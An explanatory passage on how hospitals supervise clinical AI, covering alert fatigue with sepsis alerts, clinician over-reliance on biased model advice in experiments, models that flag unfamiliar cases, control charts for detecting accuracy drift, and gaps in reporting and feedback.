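Hospitals usually leave the final decision to a doctor or nurse, who is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. This can fail because people ignore the alerts. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that clinicians responded to almost 90% of alerts from the sepsis-detection system TREWS, whose developers say that most systems get a response to only 6–45%. Ignoring alerts is understandable when seven out of eight are false.

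Clinicians can also trust AI advice too much. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from a good model raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The researchers also built models with deliberate shortcuts, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these biased models lowered accuracy to about 11 points below the unaided level. Some clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, and these often highlighted irrelevant areas. Even with the images, biased advice left accuracy about 9 points below the unaided level.

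Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. In another 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. Both experiments took place outside normal hospital work. The effect may be smaller on wards, where doctors can examine the patient or ask a colleague, though they also have less time.

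Developers can make supervision easier by having the software flag cases that need attention. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which checks whether a patient's data resemble its training data and marks unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. COMPOSER is designed to do what experienced firefighters do when a scene seems odd. A newer version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, relies on the quick score in clear cases. When the score is uncertain, it sends the case to a language model for a slower review of 19 conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms.

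### Watching for change after installation

A model that works when a hospital installs it may get worse as patients, tests and treatments change. Hospitals can check for this with a control chart, a method borrowed from factories. Staff plot a measure of the model's accuracy each week and investigate when it falls outside the range that chance would normally produce.

A drop in a model's accuracy is slow to detect when the number of alerts is small. Suppose a hospital gets 50 alerts a week, and usually 10 of them (20%) are correct. A common rule is to investigate only results more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means a week with one correct alert or none. If the model's true rate fell to 10%, each week would have about a 3% chance of being that bad, so the hospital would wait about 30 weeks on average before investigating. Methods that add up small shortfalls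 from week to week detect the drop faster.

Outcomes can also take a long time to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking an earlier outcome instead, such as whether a model meant to predict 30-day survival still predicts 5-day survival. This shortens the delay, but doctors' actions can change the earlier outcome too.

A hospital could get clean feedback by withholding alerts for a few randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues note that this is ethically problematic because once doctors rely on a system, patients without alerts may receive worse care. The case for withholding alerts is strongest when nobody knows whether they help, which is also when a hospital has the least reason to have turned them on for everyone.

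Even when staff notice a mistake, other hospitals may never hear about it. Price argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that American reporting rules are designed for injuries to particular patients. They don't cover problems such as lower accuracy for one group of patients, and hospitals have no obvious way to share what they find.

AI can also improve the feedback that doctors receive. In a randomised trial at two San Diego emergency departments, a language model was used to review patients' records and give some doctors prompt feedback on whether their sepsis care had met the national standard. Clairyon (2026), the company that sells the system, reports that doctors who received this feedback met the standard in 82.9% of cases, compared with 70.1% for those who did not. Its announcement gives no survival figures.
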